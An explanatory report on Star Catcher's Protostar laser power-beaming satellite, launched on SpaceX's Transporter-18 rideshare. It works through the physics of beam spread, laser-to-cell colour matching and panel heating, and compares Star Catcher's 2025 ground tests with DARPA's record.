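# Protostar, the prototype laser power grid for satellites and space data centers that SpaceX launched in October 2026

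## What did SpaceX launch, and whose laser grid is it?

Protostar is the first test satellite of Star Catcher Industries, a startup in Jacksonville, Florida, that wants to sell electric power to other companies' satellites. Star Catcher plans to point Protostar's laser at the solar panels of a second, smaller spacecraft and measure how much electricity the panels produce. This is a form of power beaming, which sends energy as a beam of light or microwaves to a receiver that turns it into electricity. SpaceX carried Protostar to orbit from California on October 1, 2026, on a flight with 130 payloads from many owners.

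SpaceX launched the Protostar hardware, but the planned laser power grid belongs to Star Catcher. Two days before the launch, Leong (2026) previewed the test for the technology site HotHardware in *SpaceX To Launch Prototype Laser Grid For AI Data Centers In Space*. On its own, the title could easily suggest that SpaceX is building a laser network for its own computers in orbit, but the article describes Star Catcher's attempt to send concentrated laser energy from one spacecraft to another.

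Calling Protostar a grid also overstates what SpaceX launched. The day before launch, Rabie (2026) explained in *This Satellite Could Be the First Step Toward a Power Grid* that Protostar is one satellite and that its target is a cubesat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimeter cubes, with an off-the-shelf solar panel attached. The test doesn't involve a data center. Computing in orbit is one of several markets that Star Catcher hopes to supply later, along with Earth observation and military satellites.

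The confusion is understandable. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already pass internet traffic to one another by laser, and the company plans to build computing satellites of its own. The same rocket also carried a prototype AI satellite from Google, as Wall (2026) reported on the morning of the flight in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*. Google's project is called Suncatcher and is unrelated to Star Catcher.

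### The launch

SpaceX launched the Transporter-18 mission on a Falcon 9 rocket. It lifted off at 11:32 a.m. Pacific time from Space Launch Complex 4 East at Vandenberg Space Force Base, according to NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026). NASA had supported three of the small spacecraft on board. Next Spaceflight, a site that tracks launches, lists the flight as a success.

Transporter missions are rideshares, on which SpaceX sets the date and orbit and sells places to anyone whose satellite fits. A satellite operator who wants a particular orbit on a particular date usually has to buy a whole rocket, and Next Spaceflight lists the price of a Falcon 9 as $74 million. Rideshare places start at $350,000 for a payload of up to 50 kilograms, less than half a percent of that price. Customers give up most of the choice of date and orbit, but for a startup with a small satellite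 to test, the savings are usually worth it.

Many customers deal with brokers instead of SpaceX. The brokers book places in bulk, attach the satellites to release mechanisms and handle the paperwork. Exolaunch (2026), a German broker, says it deployed 49 satellites on the previous flight, Transporter-17. That flight is a fair example of what happens after liftoff. The rocket's upper stage made a short correction burn about 51 minutes into the flight and then released all but one of its satellites over roughly 20 minutes (Spaceflight Now, *Fire detectors, military tech demos, 3D printers among SpaceX rideshare payloads*, 2026). The stage fired its engine twice more before releasing the last one, a South Korean Earth observation satellite, about two and a half hours after launch.

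Star Catcher developed the laser, and SpaceX only launched it. It flew on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission that carried largely unrelated payloads. These included the first Otter, a satellite-servicing craft from Starfish Space, the first satellite from Cowboy Space, and a NASA astrophysics probe, as Boyle (2026) reported in *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*.

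The day after the launch, Antipov (2026) reported in *Орбитальным дата-центрам готовят лазерную подзарядку из космоса*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that SpaceX had launched Protostar from Vandenberg as part of Transporter-18. Antipov gives no time for the satellite's separation from the rocket and mentions no first radio contact. A rocket's flight can count as a success even if one of its satellites fails to separate or never makes contact, so Protostar's launch is better documented than its condition afterwards.

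### Star Catcher and its plan

Andrew Rush, the chief executive, and Michael Snyder, the chief technology officer, founded Star Catcher in 2024. Both came from Made In Space, a company known for 3D printing in orbit, and from Redwire, the space manufacturer that later bought it; Rush had been chief executive of Made In Space and president of Redwire, according to EngineerIT. Star Catcher had raised $88 million by May 2026, according to the Space.com report *Star Catcher just raised $65 million*.

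Star Catcher plans to launch a fleet of satellites that it calls power nodes. Each node would gather sunlight through a set of lenses, turn it into laser light at wavelengths that solar cells convert well, and aim that light at a customer's satellite. The beam would land on the satellite's existing solar panels, so the customer would need no special receiver. In its company profile on SpaceNews' *star catcher industries* page, Star Catcher offers tens of watts to tens of thousands of watts, at intensities of up to ten suns. One sun is the intensity of sunlight near Earth above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square meter, so ten suns would be around 13,600 watts per square meter.

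Those figures are for a service that does not exist yet. Star Catcher wants a working grid by the end of the decade, and Rabie describes Protostar as a small-scale version of the satellites that would form it.

Star Catcher's proposed service is fairly similar to an electricity grid on the ground in one respect. A household draws on a shared supply when it needs to, rather than owning a power station big enough for its busiest hour. A satellite today has only the panels and battery installed before launch, and the panels slowly degrade with age and radiation. Star Catcher proposes that a satellite could buy extra power for the few minutes or hours when it is busy.

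Rush argues that this shortage is already holding the industry back. In an interview with the trade publication Via Satellite, which EngineerIT summarized, Rush said satellites in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometers high) run on around 1,000 to 1,500 watts, and compared that to what a refrigerator needs. Newer uses such as direct connections to mobile phones and onboard processing need about 5,000 to 20,000 watts. Rush has power to sell, which is a reason for some caution in using these numbers to forecast demand. But the limit is real, and it comes from how satellites make and store electricity.

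### Panels, batteries and eclipse

Nearly every satellite near Earth runs on solar panels. Good panels use triple-junction cells, which have three stacked layers that each absorb a different band of color. These cells turn roughly 30 percent of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, so a square meter facing the Sun yields a little over 400 watts. A satellite needs just under 4 square meters of panel to get 1,500 watts, and about 49 square meters to get 20,000. The larger panel has to fold up for launch, open without jamming, and turn to follow the Sun while the rest of the satellite points somewhere else. It also creates more drag in the thin air at low altitudes, which lowers the satellite's orbit.

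A satellite 550 kilometers up circles Earth in about 96 minutes, and on many orbits it spends up to 36 of those minutes in Earth's shadow. During this eclipse, its solar panels produce nothing, so a battery has to run everything on board.

An eclipse costs the designer twice, because the satellite needs the battery and also needs extra panel area to recharge it. Suppose a satellite uses a steady 1,000 watts. Over 36 minutes in the dark it takes 600 watt-hours from its battery. In the 60 sunlit minutes that follow, the panels must supply the usual 1,000 watts and put those 600 watt-hours back. If we ignore losses in the battery, the rule is

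panel power = steady load × (1 + minutes in shade ÷ minutes in sunlight)

which here gives 1,000 × (1 + 36/60), or 1,600 watts. The satellite has to carry 60 percent more panel than its equipment would need in constant sunlight.

The battery also has to be much bigger than 600 watt-hours. A satellite at this height orbits Earth about 15 times a day, so its battery can discharge and recharge about 5,500 times a year. A phone battery would wear out long before that. Shallow cycles do less damage, so engineers use only a small part of the capacity each time. If they use a third, the satellite in the example needs a capacity of 1,800 watt-hours, about the same as thirty laptop batteries.

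A laser from another spacecraft could help in either part of the orbit. In sunlight it would add to the light the panels already receive. In eclipse it would replace sunlight, and if it kept the panels producing 1,000 watts throughout, the example satellite could manage with smaller panels and a modest reserve battery. But the power node needs energy to send, so it must either be on an orbit that keeps it in sunlight while its customer is in eclipse or carry large batteries. A designer who leaves out panels and batteries also has to trust that the beam will be there on every orbit for years. Early customers seem more likely to treat beamed power as a supplement.

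Some satellites avoid most of the problem through their choice of orbit. Transporter-18 went to a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to the poles. Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity turns the plane of such an orbit by about one degree a day. This matches Earth's movement around the Sun, so the orbit keeps roughly the same angle to the Sun all year. Most sun-synchronous orbits still cross Earth's shadow on every circuit, but one type, the dawn-dusk orbit, follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in sunlight nearly all the time.

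### What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main job is to run computer chips, chiefly for AI. Plenty of other satellites carry a processor to support their main work, for example by sorting their own pictures before sending them down. Leong mentions such "edge-computing" modules among the equipment that is increasing demand for power. An orbital data center's product is the computing itself, and its customers may be people on the ground whose work has nothing to do with space.

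Such a satellite would need a great deal of electricity. A single high-end data center AI chip draws a kilowatt or more, which is about the total power Rush gives for a typical satellite in low Earth orbit, and large AI systems use thousands of these chips. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat. Because a vacuum has no air or water to carry the heat away, the satellite has to radiate it from large, cool surfaces.

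A company that sells power in orbit has an obvious reason to talk about AI, and Rush lists AI computing among the uses held back by a lack of power. But an orbital data center can need a lot of electricity without needing it beamed from elsewhere. Its operator can instead fit bigger panels, or choose a dawn-dusk orbit and mostly do without a battery.

### A beam for power and a beam for data

Lasers do two different jobs between satellites, and "laser grid" could describe either. A laser data link carries information. The transmitter varies its light very rapidly, and a telescope with a sensitive detector at the other end converts the variations into ones and zeros. The light may arrive at far less than a thousandth of a watt, which is enough as long as the detector can still distinguish the signal from background noise. Starlink's lasers work this way, and satellites sharing one computing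 task would need similar links.

A power beam's performance depends on how many watts reach the panel and how many of those the panel converts to electricity. Light that spreads past the panel's edge earns the seller nothing and may heat something that should stay cool. A data link's beam can spread much wider than the receiving telescope with little harm, as long as the telescope collects enough light.

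Laser data links and laser power transmission share one hard problem, acquisition and tracking, which means finding another spacecraft and keeping the beam on it as both move. Experience with data links helps with this but not with the rest of the job, because a data link can work well while delivering far too little energy to run a small lamp.

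## How can a laser power an ordinary solar panel?

A solar cell converts light into electricity whether it comes from the Sun or a laser, so receiving power is the easier part of Star Catcher's plan. Sending it is harder because a power node would have to collect sunlight, turn it into laser light and hold the beam on a panel hundreds of kilometers away. Each step loses energy, mostly as heat in one of the two spacecraft.

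### From sunlight to laser light

The nodes are to collect sunlight with lightweight Fresnel lenses, according to New Space Economy's *Star Catcher Company Profile* (2026). A conventional lens bends light only at its surfaces, so the glass between them mostly adds weight. A Fresnel lens has the same surface slopes, arranged as fine ridges on a thin sheet. NASA credits the engineer Mark O'Neill as one of the first to see that such a lens could focus sunlight onto a small, expensive solar cell and produce as much electricity as a larger cell without a lens. An arched version still focuses well when bent slightly out of shape, which is useful for a thin lens that has to unfold in orbit. NASA used O'Neill's lens on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 whose ion engine needed a lot of electricity.

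Ahmad (2025), in a company profile for the Space Frontier Foundation, describes each planned node as a satellite 15 to 20 meters on each side that would orbit at about 1,500 kilometers and could beam up to 100 kilowatts. If its whole face collects light, the node would receive roughly 300 to 540 kilowatts of sunlight over 225 to 400 square meters. It would have to convert 18 to 33 percent of that sunlight into laser light to beam 100 kilowatts.

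Star Catcher has not disclosed whether its nodes will generate electricity to power their lasers. In Engine's *#StartupsEverywhere*, a series of interviews with startup founders, Rush speaks of "converting concentrated solar energy into optical and near-infrared light", which could describe a process with or without an electrical step. The summaries from IET, the British engineering institution, and in heise online's *Star Catcher beams energy with record power* are also unclear on this point. Only New Atlas' *Star Catcher breaks DARPA's record for beaming power wirelessly* describes solar panels powering a laser, which emits several wavelengths, but this is a journalist's description without a supporting quotation from Star Catcher.

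Rush's earlier account didn't include lasers. Speaking in early 2025 in *Episode 2 Featuring Andrew Rush of Star Catcher*, Rush was asked by the hosts, Bradshaw and Kamiar, for a kindergarten-level explanation. Rush described mirrors and magnifying glasses that would collect sunlight, leave out the wavelengths that solar panels can't use, and redirect the rest to satellites 100 to 2,000 kilometers away. Taken literally, that can't work. The Sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so sunlight reaches a mirror from slightly different directions and leaves it with at least the same spread. After 100 kilometers, the light would cover a patch more than 900 meters wide, and the mirror would have to be about that wide to deliver light even as intense as ordinary sunlight.

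Redirected sunlight works over short distances. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Power Beaming Technology Demonstrated by Star Catcher* describes a test in a Florida football stadium that sent "concentrated solar energy" over 100 meters, where sunlight's half-degree spread is less than a meter. Star Catcher moved to lasers for its longer-range work because their light leaves in almost parallel waves.

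Engineers know two ways to turn sunlight into laser light. A solar-pumped laser sends concentrated sunlight straight into a crystal or other laser material without using electricity, but laboratory versions have converted only a few percent of the light. The usual method is to make electricity with solar cells and use it to run lasers. *Power, delivered anywhere*, the website of PowerLight Technologies, an American company that has worked on the technology for fifteen years, defines optical power beaming as converting electricity to laser light and back to electricity. If solar cells convert 30 percent of the sunlight and the lasers convert half of the electricity, Ahmad's node could emit roughly 45 to 80 kilowatts. That is closer to the advertised 100 kilowatts than the 12 to 22 that a solar-pumped laser would produce at 4 percent efficiency, so the node seems much more likely to make electricity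 first.

### How wide the beam gets

Even a perfect laser beam spreads, because light is a wave and fans out slightly after passing through any opening. For a beam focused on a distant target, the width of the spot is roughly

spot diameter ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture

where the aperture is the width of the lens or mirror that sends the beam out. The result is the width of the bright central disk, which holds about 84 percent of the light. Near-infrared light with a wavelength of 850 nanometers (billionths of a meter), sent through an aperture of 0.3 meters, makes a spot about 0.7 meters wide at 100 kilometers and 7 meters wide at 1,000 kilometers. Real lasers do somewhat worse.

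The longer distance matters more for the planned grid. A node at an altitude of 1,500 kilometers is at least 950 kilometers from a customer at 550 kilometers. Ahmad gives each node a service radius of 2,000 kilometers, and at that distance the same beam would be 14 meters wide. A satellite with 4 square meters of panel in the brightest part of a 7-meter spot would catch about a third of the light.

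A wider aperture narrows the spot in proportion. To put a 2-meter spot on a satellite 2,000 kilometers away, a node needs an aperture of about 2.1 meters, slightly smaller than the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-meter main mirror. New Space Economy reports that, according to Star Catcher, each node could use adaptive mirrors to serve as many as 50 satellites at once; Ahmad's figure is 40. If 50 customers share 100 kilowatts equally, each gets 2 kilowatts of light. But a node with dozens of Hubble-sized mirrors would be very hard to build, so distant customers might have to take turns.

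The node must also aim very precisely. A pointing error of one microradian, or one millionth of a radian, shifts the far end of the beam by one millionth of the beam's length. The shift is 10 centimeters at 100 kilometers and 1 meter at 1,000 kilometers. If the beam makes a 2-meter spot on a 2-meter panel, a 1-meter shift would waste much of the light.

Both spacecraft are also moving, and light takes about 3.3 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers. At that distance, the light a node uses to locate its customer is 3.3 milliseconds old when it arrives, and the beam takes another 3.3 milliseconds to reach the customer. A customer crossing the line of sight at 5 kilometers per second travels 33 meters in the total time, so the node has to aim at where the panel will be when the beam arrives.

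Ahmad says that the nodes can track customers from their orbital elements, the numbers that describe an orbit, and that customers won't need to carry beacons. The node can use these to point in the right direction, but predictions from publicly available elements are often wrong by a kilometer or so, and even good satellite navigation data has errors of a meter or more. Some kind of camera would presumably have to take over for the final aim. In eclipse, the node might have to light up the customer first.

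Microwaves spread by the same rule, but at 5.8 gigahertz, a frequency that engineers often consider for power beaming, their wavelength is about 5 centimeters, some 60,000 times the laser's. A microwave transmitter would therefore have to be about 18 kilometers wide to make the 7-meter spot that the laser makes with a 0.3-meter aperture. Solar cells can't convert microwaves either, so each customer would need a special antenna. Microwaves pass through cloud, which is why planners have traditionally preferred them for sending power from orbit to Earth, according to Envirotec's *‘Power grid in space’ startup raises $65m*. That advantage doesn't matter between satellites, because there is no cloud between them.

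### Matching the color to the cell

A solar cell is made of a semiconductor, in which an electron needs a minimum amount of energy, called the band gap, to move freely and carry current. Light delivers energy in packets called photons. A photon with less energy than the band gap passes through without effect, while one with more frees a single electron and the excess energy becomes heat.

A photon's energy in electronvolts equals 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometers. A blue photon at 450 nanometers carries about 2.8 electronvolts, while the band gap of silicon is 1.1, so a silicon cell turns at least 60 percent of that photon's energy into heat. Infrared photons with wavelengths beyond about 1,100 nanometers have too little energy for silicon to use. Sunlight contains both kinds of light, so a simple cell loses energy at both ends of the spectrum.

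With a laser, the designer can avoid most of both losses by choosing a color whose photons have slightly more energy than the band gap. Fleming (2026), in a presentation at the Space Power Workshop, gives the example of a laser with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometers, or 1.17 electronvolts per photon, and an indium gallium arsenide cell with a band gap of 1.1 electronvolts. Only about 6 percent of each photon's energy is surplus, and a layer of the cell material less than four thousandths of a millimeter thick absorbs 95 percent of the light.

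Even with a perfect color match, a cell loses some energy. Some electrons fall back to a lower energy level before they reach the wiring, and a cell's voltage is always lower than its band gap would suggest. Still, cells made for laser light convert it much more efficiently than cells in sunlight do. The University of Ottawa's *Powering your phone with a laser* describes research, published in May 2025, on converters that exceed 50 percent efficiency with infrared light.

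Star Catcher, however, promises to work with panels that its customers already own, which were designed for sunlight. On N2K Networks' podcast *T-Minus* (2025), Rush gave the usable range as roughly 400 to 1,100 nanometers. The best wavelength depends on the panel. For silicon cells, it is perhaps around 950 or 1,000 nanometers. Gallium arsenide, the other common material in space, has a larger band gap, so it lets most light beyond about 870 nanometers pass through. In a June 2026 interview reported by The Space Show (2026), Rush acknowledged that the two kinds of cell have different requirements and described a laser system with several wavelengths.

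The triple-junction cells on most high-end satellites are even more demanding. In a typical cell, the top layer absorbs visible light up to about 670 nanometers, the middle layer absorbs near-infrared light up to about 880 nanometers, and the bottom layer, made of germanium, absorbs longer wavelengths.

The layers are connected in series, like three batteries end to end, so the same current has to flow through all of them, and the layer that produces the least current limits the whole stack. If an 850-nanometer laser shines on such a cell in the dark, only the middle layer receives light it can absorb, and the cell delivers almost no power. Matching the laser light to this type of panel requires at least three colors at once, in the right proportions.

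To estimate how well this might work, suppose the beam mixes light at 640, 850 and 1,000 nanometers, with equal numbers of photons in each color. One photon of each color carries 1.94, 1.46 and 1.24 electronvolts, or 4.64 together. Those three photons push one electron's worth of charge through the stack, and a typical cell of this type works at about 2.4 volts, so the electrical energy is 2.4 electronvolts. The efficiency is therefore 2.4 ÷ 4.64, or about 52 percent, before reflection and a few smaller losses. This is much better than the 30 percent the same cell gets from sunlight, but less than double. When heise online writes that concentrated light can improve the efficiency of panels by two to ten times, it must mean their output, and most of any increase on that scale has to come from sending more light.

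The balance of colors also has to hold across the whole panel. If one color is 20 percent too weak, the output drops by about 20 percent, and the extra light in the other two colors only warms the cell. Longer wavelengths spread more. From the same 0.3-meter aperture, the 640-nanometer light would make a spot 5 meters wide at 1,000 kilometers, and the 1,000-nanometer light would make one 8 meters wide. To correct for this, a designer would have to give each color a different aperture or focus.

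Uneven brightness causes a similar problem. A panel contains strings of cells in series, and the dimmest cell limits the output of its string, just as the weakest layer limits the output of a cell. Sunlight falls evenly across a panel, but a laser spot is naturally brightest in the middle, so Star Catcher needs optics that make the beam uniform to avoid wasting some of the light at the center.

### How much of the energy arrives

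End-to-end efficiency is the share of the energy collected at the source that becomes usable electricity at the receiver. Star Catcher doesn't appear to have published a figure for its planned grid. The values below are reasonable assumptions for good equipment.

| Step | Assumed efficiency | Left from 1,000 watts of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight to electricity on the node | 30% | 300 watts |
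| Electricity to laser light | 50% | 150 watts |
| Laser light that lands on the panel | 90% | 135 watts |
| Laser light to electricity in the panel | 50% | 67.5 watts |

About 7 percent of the sunlight a node collects reaches the customer as electricity, while a panel in direct sun converts 30 percent. A node needs about 11 square meters of collector to deliver one kilowatt, which the customer could generate in sunlight with 2.5 square meters of its own panel.

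The 90 percent in the third row is optimistic. The bright central disk holds only 84 percent of the light, so catching 90 percent would require a panel noticeably wider than the spot or optics that shape the beam. With the 7-meter spot and 4-square-meter panel from earlier, only about a third of the light lands on the panel, and the total falls to between 2 and 3 percent.

The power a panel receives also depends on its angle to the beam. According to The Space Show's summary, Rush said that customers won't need to change their orientation to receive power, but a panel that faces the Sun doesn't usually face the node too. A beam that arrives 60 degrees off the perpendicular spreads over twice the area, so a panel that it would just cover head-on catches only half of it. A beam from behind produces no power in most panels, because they have cells on only one side. In eclipse, the satellite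 could turn its panels toward the node if they can rotate and it has no more urgent need to point elsewhere.

Low efficiency alone doesn't rule out laser power, because sunlight in space is free. In eclipse, the beam should be compared with a battery, which returns about 90 percent of the energy the panels put into it. A satellite that charges its own battery can use about 27 percent of the energy in the sunlight, roughly four times what the beam would deliver, but it has to carry the battery and the extra panels needed to charge it.

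The node would also have to shed a lot of heat. If its lasers turn half of their electricity into light, a node that emits 100 kilowatts of light also produces 100 kilowatts of heat from the lasers alone. Semiconductor lasers work best near room temperature, and a radiator at 27 °C with two exposed faces sheds about 830 watts per square meter. Cooling the lasers would therefore take about 120 square meters of radiator, a third or more of the node's area.

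Nodes pass through Earth's shadow too, unless they follow a dawn-dusk orbit. Ahmad reports that Star Catcher plans a smaller number of relay satellites at higher altitudes, which would stay in sunlight and send power to the nodes. If a node turns the relay's light into electricity and uses it to make a new laser beam, the energy goes through the table's last three steps twice. On the same assumptions, the customer would receive about 1.5 percent.

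### Can the panel take the heat?

Star Catcher says its customers will generate two to ten times more power without any modification, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Star Catcher claims new record for wireless optical power transmission*. The cells can probably produce the current. Rush said on *T-Minus* that output rises roughly in proportion to the amount of light, and that laboratory cells had worked at 30 or 40 suns. But a laboratory can cool a small cell with a metal block or flowing water, while a solar panel in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it from its front and back.

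Ten suns put about 13,600 watts on one square meter of panel. If half becomes electricity, the other 6,800 watts become heat, and the panel warms up until it radiates 6,800 watts. The amount that a surface radiates depends on its temperature:

heat radiated = 2 × emissivity × σ × area × T⁴

The 2 is for the panel's two faces. Emissivity is how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and 0.9 is a fair value for a panel. T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Solving for T gives 508 kelvins, or about 235 °C.

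The same calculation works for weaker beams. The table compares the panel's output from the laser alone with the 408 watts per square meter it would produce in direct sunlight, assuming it converts half of the laser light and 30 percent of sunlight into electricity.

| Laser intensity | Electricity from the laser, per square meter | Compared with direct sun | Panel temperature in eclipse | Panel temperature in sunlight |
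|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sun | 680 watts | 1.7 times | 13 °C | 83 °C |
| 2 suns | 1,360 watts | 3.3 times | 67 °C | 115 °C |
| 5 suns | 3,400 watts | 8.3 times | 154 °C | 181 °C |
| 10 suns | 6,800 watts | 17 times | 235 °C | 252 °C |

These temperatures are on the low side, because the calculation leaves out heat from Earth and the efficiency that cells lose as they get hotter. A triple-junction cell loses about 0.006 volts for each degree Celsius of warming, so at 235 °C it would have lost around half of its 2.4 volts. Its efficiency would fall to about 25 percent, and more of the light would become heat. The temperature would then climb toward 290 °C, reducing the electrical output further.

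Ordinary panels aren't made for such temperatures. Makers of panels for small satellites typically quote upper limits of about 100 to 125 °C. Many of these panels are circuit boards with cells glued and soldered on, and common tin-lead solder melts at 183 °C. Better panels use welded joints and tougher adhesives, but repeated swings between the beam's heat and the cold of eclipse would strain those too.

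BepiColombo, the European and Japanese mission to Mercury, is good evidence that solar panels can survive intense light if engineers design them for it, but Star Catcher's customers would mostly have panels that were not designed for it. Rush cited the probe in the N2K Networks interview, saying that it receives 12 times the light found near Earth, uses off-the-shelf cells and generates about 12 times the power. But sunlight at Mercury is only about 4.6 to 10.6 times as strong as it is near Earth, depending on where the planet is in its orbit. BepiColombo's engineers also gave it special high-temperature panels and planned to tilt them away from the Sun to keep them below about 200 °C, which reduces the power they produce.

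Star Catcher plans to limit heat on the receiver partly through its choice of laser color. Ahmad says that the beam will use the wavelengths most compatible with triple-junction cells, in part for this reason. Because a panel converts well-chosen laser light more efficiently than sunlight, it needs only about six suns of laser light to produce ten times its normal output. Even with this color match, the panel would reach a calculated temperature of about 174 °C in eclipse.

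A less intense beam is the more convincing answer. Star Catcher also offers beams of only a fraction of one sun, according to a SpaceNews profile of the company. A panel lit at two suns during an eclipse would stay near 67 °C and produce about three times its normal power, which most panels could probably tolerate.

Eclipse is also the best time to use the beam, because the panel starts cold and isn't absorbing sunlight too. Mantis, a startup that competes with Star Catcher, wants satellites in nearly constant sunlight to send laser power to others in Earth's shadow, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Startup Aims to Beam Laser Power to Satellites in Eclipse*. A customer that only wants to keep working in the dark needs no more than its panel's normal output, which a beam six tenths as intense as sunlight would provide.

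Short bursts could allow higher intensities, although Star Catcher doesn't seem to have proposed them in public. A light panel might weigh 3 kilograms per square meter and would warm by roughly 2.5 °C per second at ten times the intensity of sunlight. Starting from −50 °C in eclipse, it would pass 100 °C in just over a minute. That could be long enough for a short radar observation, but a computer that runs all day would need a battery for the time between bursts. Rapid flickering wouldn't help, because the panel's temperature depends on the average power.

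The wiring may be another limit. Ten times the power from the same panel means roughly ten times the current. The heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the wires would produce about a hundred times as much heat. If they normally waste 1 percent of the panel's output, they would waste about 10 percent of the larger output. Fleming deals with this in purpose-built receivers by stacking layers to get a higher voltage at a lower current, but the owner of a satellite already in orbit can't rewire it. The electronics that regulate its power also have a maximum rating. An operator who wants ten times the power would have to design at least the wiring and regulators for it before launch, even if the panel stays the same.

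Sound & Video Contractor's *Star Catcher Industries breaks record for wireless power transfer* reports that Star Catcher has shone lasers on single- and triple-junction solar panels on the ground, at one to ten times the intensity of sunlight. The test shows that the cells respond to the lasers at those intensities. It doesn't show how hot the same panels would get after ten minutes in a vacuum, where there is no air to carry heat away.

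## What had been shown before the launch?

Star Catcher tested its technology three times in 2025. It sent concentrated sunlight across a football field and laser light along a runway, and it ran its tracking software on satellites already in orbit. None of these tests covered the whole system. Two other groups had sent small amounts of power by laser and by microwave in orbit, but only between a sender and receiver on the same spacecraft.

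### Sunlight across a football field

The first public test took place in March 2025 at EverBank Stadium in Jacksonville. The Jacksonville Daily Record's *Jacksonville startup Star Catcher demonstrates ability to beam power* dates it to March 19. Several other outlets say it took place on Friday, March 21, which Via Satellite (2025) gives as the date of the company's announcement.

A machine at one end of the field collected sunlight, concentrated it and aimed it at several ordinary satellite solar panels at the other end. Star Catcher gives the distance as more than 100 meters. *Star Catcher sends electricity across NFL football field* (Dinner, 2025) gives it as 300 feet, or about 90 meters, the length of the field between the goal lines. Both figures could be roughly right, because a football field is about 110 meters long with its end zones.

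Ahmad puts the power at 100 watts, but doesn't say whether this was the light the machine sent or the electricity the panels produced. Star Catcher doesn't appear to have published how long the beam ran or how much sunlight the machine collected, so outsiders can't work out the efficiency.

Rush called the stadium test the "first end-to-end test" of the technology, according to The Journal of Space Commerce. That is accurate in that energy from the Sun reached a distant panel and became electricity. But the beam was apparently plain sunlight, which spreads too fast for use between satellites. The test is therefore evidence about the collecting optics, but provides very little about the beam that the planned nodes would send.

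In *Star Catcher Beams Power Across Football Field*, Rush told Payload that the remaining work was "an integration and control and engineering challenge, not a science challenge." That seems fair, because physicists understand every step well. It is not yet known whether a small company can make all the steps work together on a satellite at a reasonable cost.

Star Catcher wanted to follow the stadium test that summer by sending hundreds of watts over more than a kilometer, enough to power several mock satellites at once. Dinner reported that the company also hoped to start launching its network as early as the end of 2025. The longer ground test took place in October, with more power than planned. The first launch came about nine months after that earliest target date and carried a single test satellite.

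### Lasers on the shuttle runway

For the October test, Star Catcher used the former space shuttle runway at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida. It aimed lasers of several colors at off-the-shelf solar panels, because multi-layer solar cells need light of several colors. The panels were more than 1 kilometer away, according to Bloomberg's *Space Startup Beams More Laser Energy to Panels Than Ever Before* and Reim's *Star Catcher Demos Laser Power Beaming 1.1 kW*. Star Catcher's *Record-Breaking Optical Power Beaming Proves Path to Scalable Power Grid for Space* (2025) reports that they produced more than 1.1 kilowatts of electricity. Bloomberg adds that Star Catcher delivered the 1.1 kilowatts "at once", so the figure isn't a sum of separate runs.

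Over several days, the lasers delivered more than 10 megajoules (about 2.8 kilowatt-hours). Panels producing 1.1 kilowatts would reach that total in about two and a half hours. Star Catcher hasn't published the length of its longest run, which would help show whether the panels had time to reach a steady temperature.

It also hasn't published the size of the panels or the intensity of the light when they produced the 1.1 kilowatts. If they converted half of the laser light, about 2.2 kilowatts had to land on them. At ten times the intensity of sunlight, this would fit on a square about 40 centimeters wide. At the intensity of sunlight, it would need about 1.6 square meters. The higher intensity would be a much harder test of the panels, while the lower one would be closer to what a cautious satellite operator might accept.

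The choice of panels is probably the most useful part of the result, because one was a triple-junction panel from Astro Digital, a satellite builder that uses the same hardware on its own spacecraft. Star Catcher also used beamed power to run equipment from several potential customers, including payloads related to orbital data centers, manufacturing in space and Earth observation. It didn't say how much power each one used, so the data center payload could have been anything from a small computer board to a full server.

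Star Catcher also beamed power to a prototype of Moon RACER, a lunar rover from the American company Intuitive Machines. The rover's batteries recharged, and according to Bloomberg it then drove around the area. In *Star Catcher and Intuitive Machines Successfully Demonstrate Power Beaming*, Christian (2025) presents this as a step toward powering vehicles in lunar craters that never get sunlight. Neither company has published how much energy the rover received, but it was a few kilowatt-hours at most unless the campaign's total was well above 10 megajoules.

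A laser is easier to focus at 1 kilometer than at the distances between satellites. The 0.3-meter aperture that would make a 7-meter spot at 1,000 kilometers could focus the same light to 7 millimeters at 1 kilometer. Turbulent air would blur the spot to a few centimeters or more, but it would still be smaller than most panels, so Star Catcher's engineers presumably had to widen the beam. A node in orbit would instead have to keep the spot from spreading wider than the panel. Aiming was also easier at 1 kilometer, because both ends stood still and an error of one microradian would have moved the spot by only a millimeter.

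In one respect, beaming laser power over the runway was harder than beaming it through the vacuum of orbit. Air absorbs and scatters some of the light, and the shimmering warm air above a Florida runway makes a laser spot flicker and wander.

### The world record

Star Catcher announced the 1.1 kilowatts as a world record for wireless optical power transmission. The previous record belonged to DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a laser delivered more than 800 watts to a receiver 8.6 kilometers away for 30 seconds, as DARPA (2025) reported that May.

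| | Star Catcher at Kennedy | DARPA at White Sands |
|---|---|---|
| Power delivered | More than 1,100 watts | More than 800 watts |
| Distance | More than 1 kilometer | 8.6 kilometers |
| Length of the record run | Not published | 30 seconds |
| Energy over the whole campaign | More than 10 megajoules | More than 1 megajoule |
| Efficiency from laser light to electricity | Not published | More than 20 percent, at shorter distances |
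| Receiver | Off-the-shelf solar panels | Purpose-built |

Star Catcher beat DARPA's power by more than a third and its total energy by roughly ten times, but DARPA's beam went about eight times as far. DARPA had claimed records for both power and distance. Of the earlier results it listed, the best with a known power was 230 watts over 1.7 kilometers for 25 seconds. A smaller, undisclosed amount had also been sent over 3.7 kilometers.

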